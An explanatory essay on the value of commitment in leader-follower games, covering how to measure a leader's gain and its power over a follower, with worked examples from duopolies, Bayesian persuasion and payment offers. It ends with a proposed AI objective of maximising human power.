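In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) introduce three measures of a leader's gain from commitment. The value of pure commitment is the leader's payoff from its best pure commitment divided by its payoff without commitment. The value of mixed commitment is the same ratio for the best mixed commitment. The third measure is the payoff from the best mixed commitment divided by the payoff from the best pure one. In the two-by-two game, the three values are 2, 2.5 and 1.25. In Stackelberg's duopoly, where the leader earned 18 instead of 16, the value of pure commitment is only 1.125.

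There is no upper limit to any of the three, even in games with two actions per player. Letchford proves this for pure commitment with a game like the following, in which the small number 0.01 could be smaller still:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

U dominates D, so in simultaneous play the follower chooses L and the leader gets 0.01. By committing to D, the leader gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much. Mixing matters far more if the 0.99 payoff is replaced with 0.02. The best pure commitment then gets the leader only 0.02, but committing to play each row half the time gets 0.51.

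These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all the leader's payoffs in Conitzer's game changes nobody's behaviour, but it lowers the ratio for mixed commitment from 2.5 to 1.75, even though the leader still gains 1.5 by committing. The ratios also require nonnegative payoffs, which rules out the game of chicken above. In games with several equilibria, they depend on which one would occur without commitment. Commitment is worth a lot by either measure in Letchford's first example, where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the leader gains 0.98.

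Commitment can bring a large gain even in games that aren't artificial, such as the traveler's dilemma, which Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) analyse in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. In the usual version, two travelers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds $2 for whoever made it and deducts $2 from the other. Each traveler wants to claim a dollar less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. If one of them can commit to claiming $100, the other does best to claim $99, and the leader gets $97. Committing to choose randomly between $99 and $100, with nearly equal probabilities, raises the leader's average payoff to almost $98. Leonardos and Melolidakis note that the leader–follower solution is also much closer than the Nash equilibrium to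 what people do in experiments.

In some classes of games, the gain does have a limit. Letchford considers n players who each send one unit of traffic through a network, where the cost of using a link is proportional to the number of players on it. Commitment can reduce the leader's cost by a factor of at most n. Even with commitment, the leader can't do better than if it had the network to itself. If it can't commit, it can still take the route it would use if alone, and its cost is then at most n times as high, even if all the others use every link of that route. Letchford also uses example networks to show that this limit can't be lowered.

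### Games in which commitment gains little or nothing

Extreme cases are a poor guide to ordinary games, so Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer also studied games with random payoffs. Commitment is often worthless in the smallest of these games, where each player has two actions. If all payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the follower has a dominant action with probability 1/2. It then takes that action whatever the leader commits to, so the leader can do no better than play its best response to that action, as it would in the Nash equilibrium.

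In larger games, the best commitment is sometimes a pure strategy even though the leader is free to mix. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, except in games with special ties, this pure strategy and the follower's response to it form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader would prefer some other action against the follower's response. It could then raise its payoff by playing that action with a small probability, without changing the response, so the pure commitment would not have been the best one. The leader must therefore mix to do better than in every Nash equilibrium.

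Korzhyk computed the best commitment in 50 random two-player games with ten actions each, and it was pure in 42% of them. Leonardos and Melolidakis's result implies that where it was pure, commitment gave the leader no more than its best Nash equilibrium, though it could still prevent a worse equilibrium. The share of games with a pure best commitment varied greatly between families, from 0% in the traveler's dilemma to 100% in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess.

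In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, mixed commitment neither helps nor hurts. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a basketball team that must guard against either a three-point or a two-point shot and concedes points only if it guards against the wrong one. If the defenders commit to guarding against the three-pointer 60% of the time, a three-point attempt yields an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, and a two-point attempt yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The attackers therefore gain nothing from knowing the probabilities.

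If the attackers commit instead, they should try for three points 40% of the time, and they again average 1.2 whichever shot the defenders guard against. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, which is the same whoever commits first. It is also each side's guaranteed payoff, the most it can secure whatever the other does. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later explained the idea with two leader–follower games, in which the follower knows the leader's probabilities but not which action was drawn.

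Committing to a pure strategy can be disastrous. In matching pennies, a leader that is seen to choose one side always loses. If it commits to heads 60% of the time, it still loses an average of 0.2 of the stake per round, while with an even split it breaks even on average. The theorem that commitment never hurts the leader therefore applies only to leaders that can commit to probabilities and hide the result of the draw until the follower has moved.

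### Ties and unstable commitments

The best mixed commitment in the two-by-two game leaves the follower indifferent between L and R. The usual assumption, strong tie-breaking, is that the follower picks whichever is better for the leader. Under weak tie-breaking, it picks whichever is worse for the leader. At p = 1/2, the leader gets 2.5 under strong tie-breaking and 0.5 under weak.

Under the weak rule, this game has no best commitment. By choosing p slightly below one-half, the leader can get a payoff as close to 2.5 as it likes, but it can never reach 2.5. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in almost all games, the leader can get as close as it likes under weak tie-breaking to its highest payoff under strong tie-breaking. Many researchers have used this result to justify the strong rule, which is simpler.

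Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that, for almost all payoffs, the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response to it that would leave the leader worse off. So when the optimal commitment is mixed, it almost always relies on the follower breaking a tie in the leader's favour.

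The two-by-two game shows why. The leader's payoff is 2 + p until p reaches one-half, and p after that. In general, as long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate as the leader shifts probability from one action to another. If there is a single best commitment, it must therefore lie at the edge of the set of commitments that produce a given response. It is then either pure or at a point where the follower is indifferent between two responses. The leader would get the same payoff from both responses only by coincidence, except in zero-sum games, where responses that are equally good for the follower must be equally bad for the leader.

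The leader usually loses a non-trivial amount if the follower breaks a tie against it. Bulinski and colleagues fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's uniformly between −W and W. The probability that the leader's best commitment is mixed and puts less than an amount Δ at risk is then at most proportional to Δ/W, so this is unlikely when W is much larger than Δ.

The leader can protect itself by staying some distance from the switching point, as it did in the previous section when the follower had to estimate the leader's probabilities. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that allow for a follower who may choose any response within some margin δ of its best one. In the two-by-two game, the follower gets 1 − 2p more from R than from L. For this difference to exceed δ, the leader must keep p below (1 − δ)/2, which limits its payoff to just under 2.5 − δ/2. With δ = 0.1, this precaution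 lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.05, whereas the payoff would fall by 2 if the follower switched to L. The most cautious choice is to commit to D for certain, which makes R better for the follower by a full unit and returns the leader's payoff to 2.

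## Whether the leader's advantage is power over the follower

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the leader commits to D and the follower plays R instead of L. This fits political scientist Robert Dahl's well-known definition of power. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he described the power of one agent, A, over another, B, as A's ability to make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway.

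Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and ordering all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A police officer who sends traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers. Dahl measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts in a certain way, minus the probability that B does it if A does not. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98. In Conitzer's game, the commitment raises the probability of R from 0 to 1, so the leader's power over that choice is 1, the highest possible value.

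The argument that the leader has power over the follower has three premises:

1. Without the commitment, the follower would have acted differently.
2. The leader made the commitment in order to change what the follower did.
3. An agent that deliberately changes another's action in this way has power over it.

### Would the follower have acted differently?

Whether the leader's advantage is power over the follower depends on what would have happened without the commitment. In Stackelberg's duopoly, the follower produces 3 units when the leader produces 6. If the two firms had chosen simultaneously, the follower would have produced 4, so the leader's commitment lowers the follower's output by one unit. If the leader had never entered the market, the follower would have produced 6, so the leader's presence lowers the follower's output by three. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of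 moving first, because the second also includes the effect of having a competitor.

Even measured against simultaneous play, the leader's power may not have a single value. In the game of chicken, a leader that commits to going straight makes the other driver dodge for certain. Without commitment, the game has three equilibria, in which the other driver dodges with probability 1, 0.8 or 0. By Dahl's measure, the leader's power is therefore 0, 0.2 or 1, depending on which equilibrium would have occurred.

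Wiese (2012), in *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox*, argues that every useful definition of power over another person needs a reference point, such as a "normal" or "ethical" situation, and that choosing one is always somewhat arbitrary. Wiese also tried comparing how much each of two people would lose if the other withdrew, a reference point that seems to avoid this choice.

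Suppose one person has a left glove, four others have a right glove each, and only a complete pair has any value, which is 1. Wiese divides this value using the Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each person a share based on what they add, on average, to the groups they might join. The owner of the left glove gets 4/5 and each of the others gets 1/20. If one of the others left, the left-glove owner's share would fall to 3/4, a loss of 1/20. If the left-glove owner left, each of the others would also lose 1/20. The losses are equal in this way for any two people in any game divided by the Shapley value. Comparing what each person would lose if the other left therefore can't show that one has power over the other, even when one gets sixteen times as much.

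### Does the leader have to intend the effect?

In the model, the leader always has this intention, because it chooses its commitment by working out how the follower will respond. The leader in Conitzer's game has no other reason to commit to D, which gives it less than U whichever column the follower chooses.

Real leaders may commit by accident. Suppose the leading firm produces 6 units because its supplier sells only machines of that size, and it has never thought about its rival. The rival still produces 3. Dahl's measure is the same as for a deliberate commitment, since it does not depend on what A intends. Dahl also allows for negative power, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn always makes the boy go swimming. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, observes that if A knows about such a reaction, A can exploit it by ordering the opposite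 of what A wants. The leader can have power in Dahl's sense without intending to influence the follower, though intention matters for whether the leader is using that power and perhaps for whether to blame it.

The accidental leader acquired its power by luck. Other people are lucky but have no power, because they have no effect on what others do. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, ask whether some of the people we call powerful are merely lucky, and quote the view that "luck is not power".

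A leader's high payoff is weak evidence of power, since the follower may just want the same thing. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) gives the example of a group of boys who vote each afternoon on what to do, with their leader making the proposals. The leader's little brother joins the group without a vote, but he gets the afternoon he wants more often than the boys who vote because his tastes resemble his brother's. Dahl similarly describes a senator who always guesses how the majority will vote and then votes with it. The voting record would put this senator among the most influential, although it is the Senate that influences the senator.

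### Is changing someone's choice enough for power over them?

One objection is that the definition covers too much. As Wiese notes, both sides of any exchange do things they would not otherwise have done. A customer gets a plumber to mend a pipe, and the plumber gets the customer to pay. Conitzer's leader plays D instead of U only because the follower's responses make D more profitable, so the follower seems to have power over the leader too.

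Dahl's account gives a partial answer, because it requires A's action to come before B's response, and the leader acts first. The follower affects the leader's decision only through its known preferences, without taking any action to do so. If the follower could first commit to a way of responding, it would have power in Dahl's sense, but it would also be the leader.

Another objection is that the follower keeps all its options and picks the one that is best for it. This matters if "power" means coercion. Dahl's definition is broader and includes any influence that changes what someone does, even if they are happy to do it. By that definition, the leader has power over the follower in Conitzer's game and in the duopoly, as long as the comparison is with simultaneous play.

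Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four distinct meanings. Some, like Dahl's, define power as influence over people, and others define it as influence over outcomes. If three people have equal chances of deciding an outcome but can't affect one another, each has a third of the power over the outcome and no power over the other two people. A leader that moves the follower from L to R has both kinds of power, but a measure of one may be a poor guide to the other.

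### Four measures of the leader's power

The leader's gain in payoff is the simplest measure of its power over the follower, but the gain can be zero even when the leader fully controls the follower's action. In the basketball example from the previous section, the attackers average 1.2 points if the defenders guard against the three-pointer 60% of the time. If the defenders commit to 61% instead, the two-pointer becomes the better shot, and if they commit to 59%, the three-pointer does. The defenders can therefore decide which shot the attackers take, but doing so raises the attackers' average to 1.22 or 1.23 points.

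The set of inducible actions contains everything the leader could get the follower to do, whether or not this would benefit the leader. The defenders can induce either shot, and the leading firm in the duopoly can induce any output from 0 to 6. The size of the set depends on which commitments the leader can make. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader limited to unconditional commitments can induce only defection. If it can commit to making its own action depend on the follower's, it can also induce cooperation.

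Control engineers have studied how much a leader can achieve with such conditional rules. In *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) consider a leader that announces its rule first but acts last. They work out what the leader would choose if it controlled both players, then look for a rule that makes the follower's part of this plan a best response. The leader could threaten severe punishment for anything else, but carrying out the threat might hurt the leader too, and the follower might not believe it. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan call a problem "linearly incentive-controllable" if the leader can succeed with a milder rule that adjusts its own action in proportion to the follower's departure from the plan.

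In the paper's first example, with the random terms set to zero, the follower picks a number f and the leader then picks a number l. The leader wants both numbers to be 0. The follower's payoff is −2f² − f + hl, where h is how much the leader's number matters to the follower. Let h be one-half. Without commitment, the leader's best response is to match f, and the follower, expecting this, picks −1/8. If the leader commits to l = 2f, the last two terms of the follower's payoff cancel, leaving −2f². The follower then picks 0, which makes l 0 as well.

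In general, the rule the leader needs is l = f/h, so the less the leader's number matters to the follower, the more strongly the leader has to react. If h is 0, no rule works, because nothing the leader does affects the follower's payoff. The leader's control thus depends on being able to reward or punish the follower.

Unlike the set of inducible actions, Dahl's measure describes the effect of a particular act. Its results are hard to compare across situations. Dahl asks whether a professor who gets ten students to attend an examination has more power than a police department that stops half the students near his office from overstaying parking limits. He concludes that any answer would be arbitrary until one decides what to treat as comparable. For the same reason, there is no natural way to compare one unit of output in the duopoly with a switch from L to R.

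Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, argued that a measure of power must also include costs. The costs of A's power are what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its strength is what B would lose by not complying. Harsanyi developed a somewhat different measure of strength for situations in which each side can put pressure on the other.

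The table applies these ideas to commitments from earlier sections. The leader's loss is what it gives up by not playing its best response to the follower's new action. The follower's loss from refusing is what it would give up by keeping to the action it would have taken in simultaneous play.

| Commitment | Leader's gain | Follower's action | Leader's cost | Follower's cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
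| Conitzer's game: play D | 1 | L → R | 1 | 1 |
| Conitzer's game: mix U and D equally | 1.5 | L → R | 0.5 | 0 |
| Duopoly: produce 6 units | 2 | 4 → 3 units | 2.25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate only if the follower does | 2 | Defect → cooperate | 2 | 2 |

In Conitzer's game, the leader's most profitable commitment is the equal mixture. Switching to it from D raises the leader's gain and lowers its cost, but reduces the strength of the leader's power to zero, because the follower then loses nothing by refusing. The follower complies only if it breaks ties in the leader's favour. If it does comply, Dahl's measure is 1 for both commitments.

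### Whose preferences shape the outcome

All of these measures cover the leader's effect on the follower, but not how much influence the follower keeps over the outcome. Napel and Widgrén define power as the sensitivity of the outcome to a player's behaviour or preferences. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", which is what would have happened if the player had acted differently or wanted something different. Several shadow outcomes are possible, so the analyst has to choose one.

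In one of their examples, an agenda setter proposes a number between 0 and 1 to five voters and needs four votes. If the proposal fails, the outcome is 0. Everyone wants the outcome to be close to their own ideal point, so a voter accepts any proposal up to twice their ideal point. The voter with the second-lowest ideal point is therefore decisive. If the agenda setter's ideal is 0.8 and the decisive voter's is 0.3, the agenda setter proposes 0.6. A small change in the agenda setter's ideal doesn't change the proposal, so the agenda setter's power is 0. Raising the decisive voter's ideal by 0.01 raises the outcome by 0.02, so that voter's power is 2. If the decisive voter's ideal is above 0.4, the agenda setter gets 0.8 and has a power of 1, while the voters have none.

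Averaged over random ideal points, the agenda setter's power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. If the five voters, who move second, act as a single body with the decisive voter's ideal point, that body's power is 0.75, slightly more than the agenda setter's.

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, replace a player's preferences with those of another player instead of changing them slightly. They start from five axioms:

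- A player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
- A player whose preferences affect the outcome as much as everyone's preferences together has a power of 1.
- If a lottery decides which of several games the players will play, a player's power is the average of its power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. This applies only if the players would get the same payoffs in each game when they all agree.
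- If a smaller change in preferences has the same effect as a larger change in another game, the player's power is proportionally greater in the first game.
- Considering additional hypothetical preferences that no player has makes no difference.

Görlach and Motz prove that only one formula satisfies all five axioms in games where the players' interests conflict. With two players, player 1's power is

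(a − b) / (c − d),

where all four terms are payoffs to player 1, judged by its actual preferences:

- a is its payoff in the actual game.
- b is its payoff if it acts on player 2's preferences.
- c is its payoff if both act on player 1's preferences.
- d is its payoff if both act on player 2's preferences.

The numerator is the effect of player 1's preferences, and the denominator is the effect those preferences would have if player 2 shared them. With more than two players, the formula averages this ratio over the other players' preferences.

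Görlach and Motz illustrate the measure with two people who divide a cake. With probability 0.9, player 1 gets all of it. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a division, and if player 1 rejects it, neither gets anything. Player 2 proposes to keep the whole cake, and player 1 accepts, since rejecting would gain nothing. Player 1 expects 90% of the cake. If player 1 wanted player 2 to have it all, the outcome would be the same, so a and b are both 0.9 and player 1's power is 0. Player 2 expects only 10% of the cake but has a power of 1, because player 2's preferences decide the division whenever the random draw doesn't give player 1 the cake.

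Their other example is closer to a leader–follower game. Two players must agree on a point on a line. Player 1's ideal point is 1 and player 2's is 2. If they fail to agree, the outcome is the status quo, 2.5. Each player's payoff is minus the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. Player 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The status quo is 0.5 away from player 2's ideal point, so player 2 accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and player 1 offers 1.5.

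Player 1's payoff is −0.5. If player 1 had player 2's preferences, it would offer 2, which is worth −1 by player 1's actual preferences. If both players wanted 1, player 1's payoff would be 0, and if both wanted 2, it would be −1. Player 1's power is therefore (−0.5 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 0.5. Player 2's payoff is also −0.5. If player 2 wanted 1, player 1 would offer 1 and player 2 would accept, an outcome worth −1 by player 2's actual preferences, so player 2's power is also 0.5. Player 1 moves first and makes the only offer, but it has no more power than player 2, who can refuse the offer.

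Measuring power by small changes in preferences gives a different result. Player 1 would still offer 1.5 if its ideal point moved slightly, so Napel and Widgrén's approach gives it a power of 0. Görlach and Motz consider this misleading, because player 1 clearly affects the outcome.

The proposer's power depends on how much the responder dislikes the status quo. If the status quo were 3, player 2 would accept an offer of 1, and the proposer would have a power of 1 and the responder 0. If it were 2, player 2 would accept nothing else, so the proposer would have a power of 0 and the responder 1. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) uses an earlier version of the measure, and vetoes have a similar role there. The European Parliament is the most powerful single institution of the three that make EU law, but the Commission and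 the Council together have far more power than the Parliament because the status quo favours them and makes their vetoes more effective.

The 2024 measure also applies to Stackelberg's duopoly. Görlach and Motz show that the power of a firm in a cartel is its profit divided by what it would earn as a monopolist, provided that it would stop producing if it cared only about another firm's profit. The same formula holds for the two firms here, and a monopolist would earn 36. Each firm therefore has a power of 16/36, or about 0.44, in simultaneous play. When one firm leads, its power is 18/36 = 0.5 and the follower's is 9/36 = 0.25, so the leader gains less power than the follower loses.

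A player can even have negative power if acting on its own preferences works against it. In another of Görlach and Motz's examples, three players with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 must choose a point. Player 1 makes an offer to player 2, who can reject it and bargain with player 3 instead. Players 2 and 3 would then meet halfway, at 0.75. Player 2 likes 0.25 just as much, so player 1 offers 0.25 and player 2 accepts. If player 3 could commit to accepting anything player 2 proposed, player 2 could get 0.5 and would refuse any worse offer from player 1. The outcome would be 0.5, which player 3 prefers to 0.25. Without that commitment, player 3's power is −0.25.

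### Dominant actions and unused commitments

A follower with a dominant action takes it whatever the leader commits to, so the first premise of the argument is false. In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader limited to unconditional commitments therefore has a power of 0 over the follower's choice by Dahl's measure. But the leader still greatly affects the follower's payoff, which is 5 if the leader cooperates and 1 if it defects. Riker describes a definition by the sociologist Georg Karlsson that measures power by the difference between these payoffs, which here is 4. By this definition, a leader can have considerable power over a follower even if it can't change the follower's choice.

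Görlach and Motz's formula gives each player a power of 0.2 when both defect. If the leader can commit to cooperating only when the follower does, each player's power rises to 0.6. The leader gains power over the follower's action, but the follower's influence on the outcome grows just as much. Görlach and Motz do not require the players' power scores to add up to 1, and they regard the sum as a sign of how much the players block one another.

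A leader may be able to commit but never do so. It then gains nothing and doesn't change the follower's action, but it could still induce the same set of actions. Most of these authors would still say it has power. Dahl defines power by what A can get B to do, Riker calls it "potential cause", and Napel and Widgrén include the consequences of hypothetical actions.

Harsanyi's costs help show how much an unused option matters. The leading firm could drive its rival's output to zero by producing 12 units, but its profit would be zero, compared with 16 in simultaneous play. Committing to 6 units would raise its profit to 18. The firm can do either, but its rival has much less reason to expect it to produce 12.

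Each measure answers a different question and requires a different choice in advance:

| Question | Measure | What has to be chosen first |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth committing? | Leader's gain | The equilibrium without commitment |
| What could the leader get the follower to do? | Inducible actions | The commitments available to the leader |
| Did the commitment change the follower's action? | Dahl's difference in probabilities | What would have happened otherwise |
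| How costly is it to use the power, or to resist it? | Harsanyi's costs | The action that counts as refusing |
| Whose preferences shape the outcome? | Görlach and Motz's formula | The preferences to substitute, here those of the other players |

The leading firm in the duopoly therefore has power over its rival in several senses. It lowers the rival's output by one unit compared with simultaneous play, or by three compared with a market the rival has to itself. The leader's preferences also have twice as much influence on the outcome as the rival's.

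## When commitment helps or harms the follower

A leader commits because it expects to gain, but the follower may gain, lose or be unaffected. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the follower gets 1 without commitment and still gets 1 when the leader commits to D. When the leader commits to playing U and D equally often, the leader's payoff rises to 2.5 and the follower's falls to 0.5, because the follower responds with R and gets 0 when the leader plays U.

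A follower that sees the commitment always gets at least its guaranteed payoff, which is the most it can secure whatever the leader does. In this game the guaranteed payoff is also 0.5, which the follower could get by tossing a coin to choose between L and R. The leader's best mixed commitment therefore leaves the follower no better off than if the leader were trying to minimize the follower's payoff, even though the leader cares only about its own.

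In Stackelberg's quantity duopoly, the leader's commitment cut the follower's profit from 16 to 9. In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader raised the follower's payoff from 1 to 3 by committing to cooperate only if the follower cooperated.

### When firms set prices

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices instead of quantities. The number of units each firm sells is 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Production costs nothing. Firm 1's profit is p₁ × (12 − 2p₁ + p₂), which is zero at prices of 0 and (12 + p₂)/2, so it peaks halfway between them, at (12 + p₂)/4. Each firm's best response is therefore to raise its price by a quarter of any increase in its rival's. If the firms choose simultaneously, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

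If firm 1 sets its price first, it knows that firm 2 will charge 3 + p₁/4. Firm 1 will then sell 15 − 1.75p₁ units, and its profit is highest at a price of 30/7, or about 4.29.

| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, choosing simultaneously | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Leader | 4.29 | 7.5 | 32.1 |
| Follower | 4.07 | 8.14 | 33.2 |

Both firms gain, and the follower gains more. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) gives a short proof that this happens whenever two identical firms compete in this way. If the follower matched the leader's price of 4.29, each would earn about 33.1. The follower earns more by charging slightly less, which takes some of the leader's customers and reduces the leader's profit to 32.1. The leader earns more than 32, since otherwise it would have kept its price at 4.

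In both duopolies, the leader wants its rival to compete less aggressively. When firms choose quantities, the leader achieves this by producing more, which lowers the price its rival can get. When they choose prices, it does so by charging more, which sends customers to its rival. In these examples, the customers' interests are opposed to the follower's. Customers pay 3 instead of 4 when a firm leads on quantity, but more than 4 when a firm leads on price.

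Each firm would rather follow on price, so it isn't obvious that either will lead. Van Damme and Hurkens let each firm either set its price early or wait to see whether its rival does. If one firm has lower costs, there is an equilibrium in which it leads and another in which its rival does. Van Damme and Hurkens select the equilibrium that is less risky for firms that don't know which one to expect, and conclude that the low-cost firm will lead. The high-cost firm gains more from following, so it is more willing to wait.

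Von Stengel proved in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (2010) that the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. The result covers games that treat the two players alike, have a single symmetric Nash equilibrium, and in which the payoff of a player who best-responds always rises, or always falls, as the other's choice increases. In the quantity duopoly, where each firm earns 16 in simultaneous play and the leader earns 18, the follower's profit therefore cannot lie between 16 and 18. An earlier version of the paper (2003) adds that such players may find it difficult to settle who moves first, because both want the same role.

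Conitzer's game is not symmetric, so the follower can get exactly what it would in simultaneous play. Asymmetric games can also allow both players to gain while the leader gains more. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) considers two players who divide fixed budgets among several prizes. Each player wins a share of a prize in proportion to what it spends on it. In some cases, both do better if one player commits first, provided its budget is large enough relative to the other's. This can happen only if they value the prizes differently, since otherwise one player's gain would be the other's loss.

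### Committing to an investigation

A leader can also change the follower's choice by committing to what information the follower will receive. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

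With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Out of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and she convicts.

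| Investigation | Guilty convicted, of 30 | Innocent convicted, of 70 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 70% |

The prosecutor raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, so by Dahl's measure his power over the verdict is 0.6. The judge is right 70% of the time either way, so her payoff doesn't change. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she can't do better by ignoring the results. The 30 innocent defendants who are convicted are worse off, but they are not players in the game.

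Someone who decides alone can never expect to lose from free information, because she could ignore it, but she may not gain from it either. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after an incriminating result, the prosecutor could implicate a few more innocent people without changing her response. He does so until the result is just convincing enough for her to convict, much as the leader in Conitzer's game plays U as often as it can while the follower still responds with R.

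The prosecutor's commitment to report the full result is essential. If he could hide results that pointed to innocence, he would, and the judge would have to treat his silence as informative.

The judge in this example considers both kinds of error equally bad. Robertson points out that wrongful convictions seem worse in reality, and shows that the prosecutor benefits even if the judge is extremely averse to them. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure, he can still design an investigation that implicates all the guilty and enough innocent people to make up a tenth of those implicated, which gives a conviction rate of 33.3%. But if he underestimated her aversion and used the original investigation, she would never be more than 50% sure and would acquit everyone.

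The prosecutor also needs to know how common guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, then at least half of those she convicts and at most half of those she acquits must be guilty. The share of guilty defendants could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 70%. If it were 20%, an investigation designed for 30% would leave the judge at most 37% sure of guilt, so she would convict no one.

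### Offers of payment

Some leaders can commit to paying the follower for choosing the action the leader prefers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, start with a game in which only the follower has a choice. Left gives the leader 0 and the follower 1, while Right gives the leader 2 and the follower 0. If the leader commits to paying 1 for Right, the follower gets 1 from either choice. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it picks Right, and each player ends up with 1. The leader gains 1 compared with the game without payments, and the follower is no worse off.

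A threat could change the follower's choice in the same way but leave the follower worse off. If the leader could bind itself to fine the follower 1 for picking Left, either choice would give the follower 0. It would then pick Right, leaving the leader with at least 2. A threat can only lower the follower's payoff from each option, while a payment can only raise it, so an offer never makes the follower worse off as long as the leader's own action stays the same.

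The follower still may not gain from an offer, because the leader needs to pay only enough to make up the difference between the follower's two options. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are sums of money. The leader's best commitment to a single action and a payment is to defect and pay the follower 1 for cooperating. The follower then gets 1 whether it cooperates or defects, and the leader gets 5 − 1 = 4 if the follower cooperates. Both players got 3 when the leader committed to cooperate only if the follower did, so the leader gains 1 by paying instead, while the follower loses 2 and ends up with no more than if both had defected.

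A leader can also combine an offer with a threat. Here is another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, with the leader choosing the row:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −1, 0 | −1, −100 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom and the follower plays Middle, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. The leader would prefer the follower to play Left, but if the leader always played Bottom, it would have to pay the follower 2 to switch, which is all the leader would gain. Instead, the leader commits to playing Top about 1% of the time. The follower then risks losing 100 if it plays Middle, which reduces Middle's expected payoff to about 1, so a payment of 1 is enough to make it choose Left. The leader gets about 0.98, and the follower's payoff falls from 2 to 0.99 even though it receives money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld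 prove that the leader could not get more than 0 with only the payment or only the commitment to a mixed strategy.

### A robot whose objective is human power

A leader's commitments may help the follower more if the leader's objective depends on what the follower can achieve. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes such an objective for AI systems. The AI tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without trying to work out which of those goals they actually have.

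In the simplest version of the measure, a person's power is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over possible goals, where each term is the probability that the person would attain that goal, raised to an exponent greater than 1. With an exponent of 2, someone who can choose either of two goals and be sure of attaining it has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If each goal were attainable only half the time, the sum would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the power would be −1 bit. An exponent above 1 therefore gives the robot a reason to make outcomes more reliable.

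Heitzig and Potham illustrate commitment with a robot that can perform task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. The person has two buttons. The robot can perform a task straight away, commit to a task for each button, or leave the buttons unlabeled and decide later how to respond.

| Robot's choice | Chance of A if the person wants A | Chance of B if the person wants B | Person's power |
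|---|---|---|---|
| Perform A straight away | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Respond to unlabelled buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Commit to a task for each button | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

A secret plan for responding to the buttons doesn't help the person, because they can't tell which one to press. The robot therefore commits if it expects the person to use the labels well. In this example, commitment gives the person more power only if they press the right button more than about 71% of the time. Below that rate, they would have more power if the robot performed one of the tasks regardless of the button pressed.

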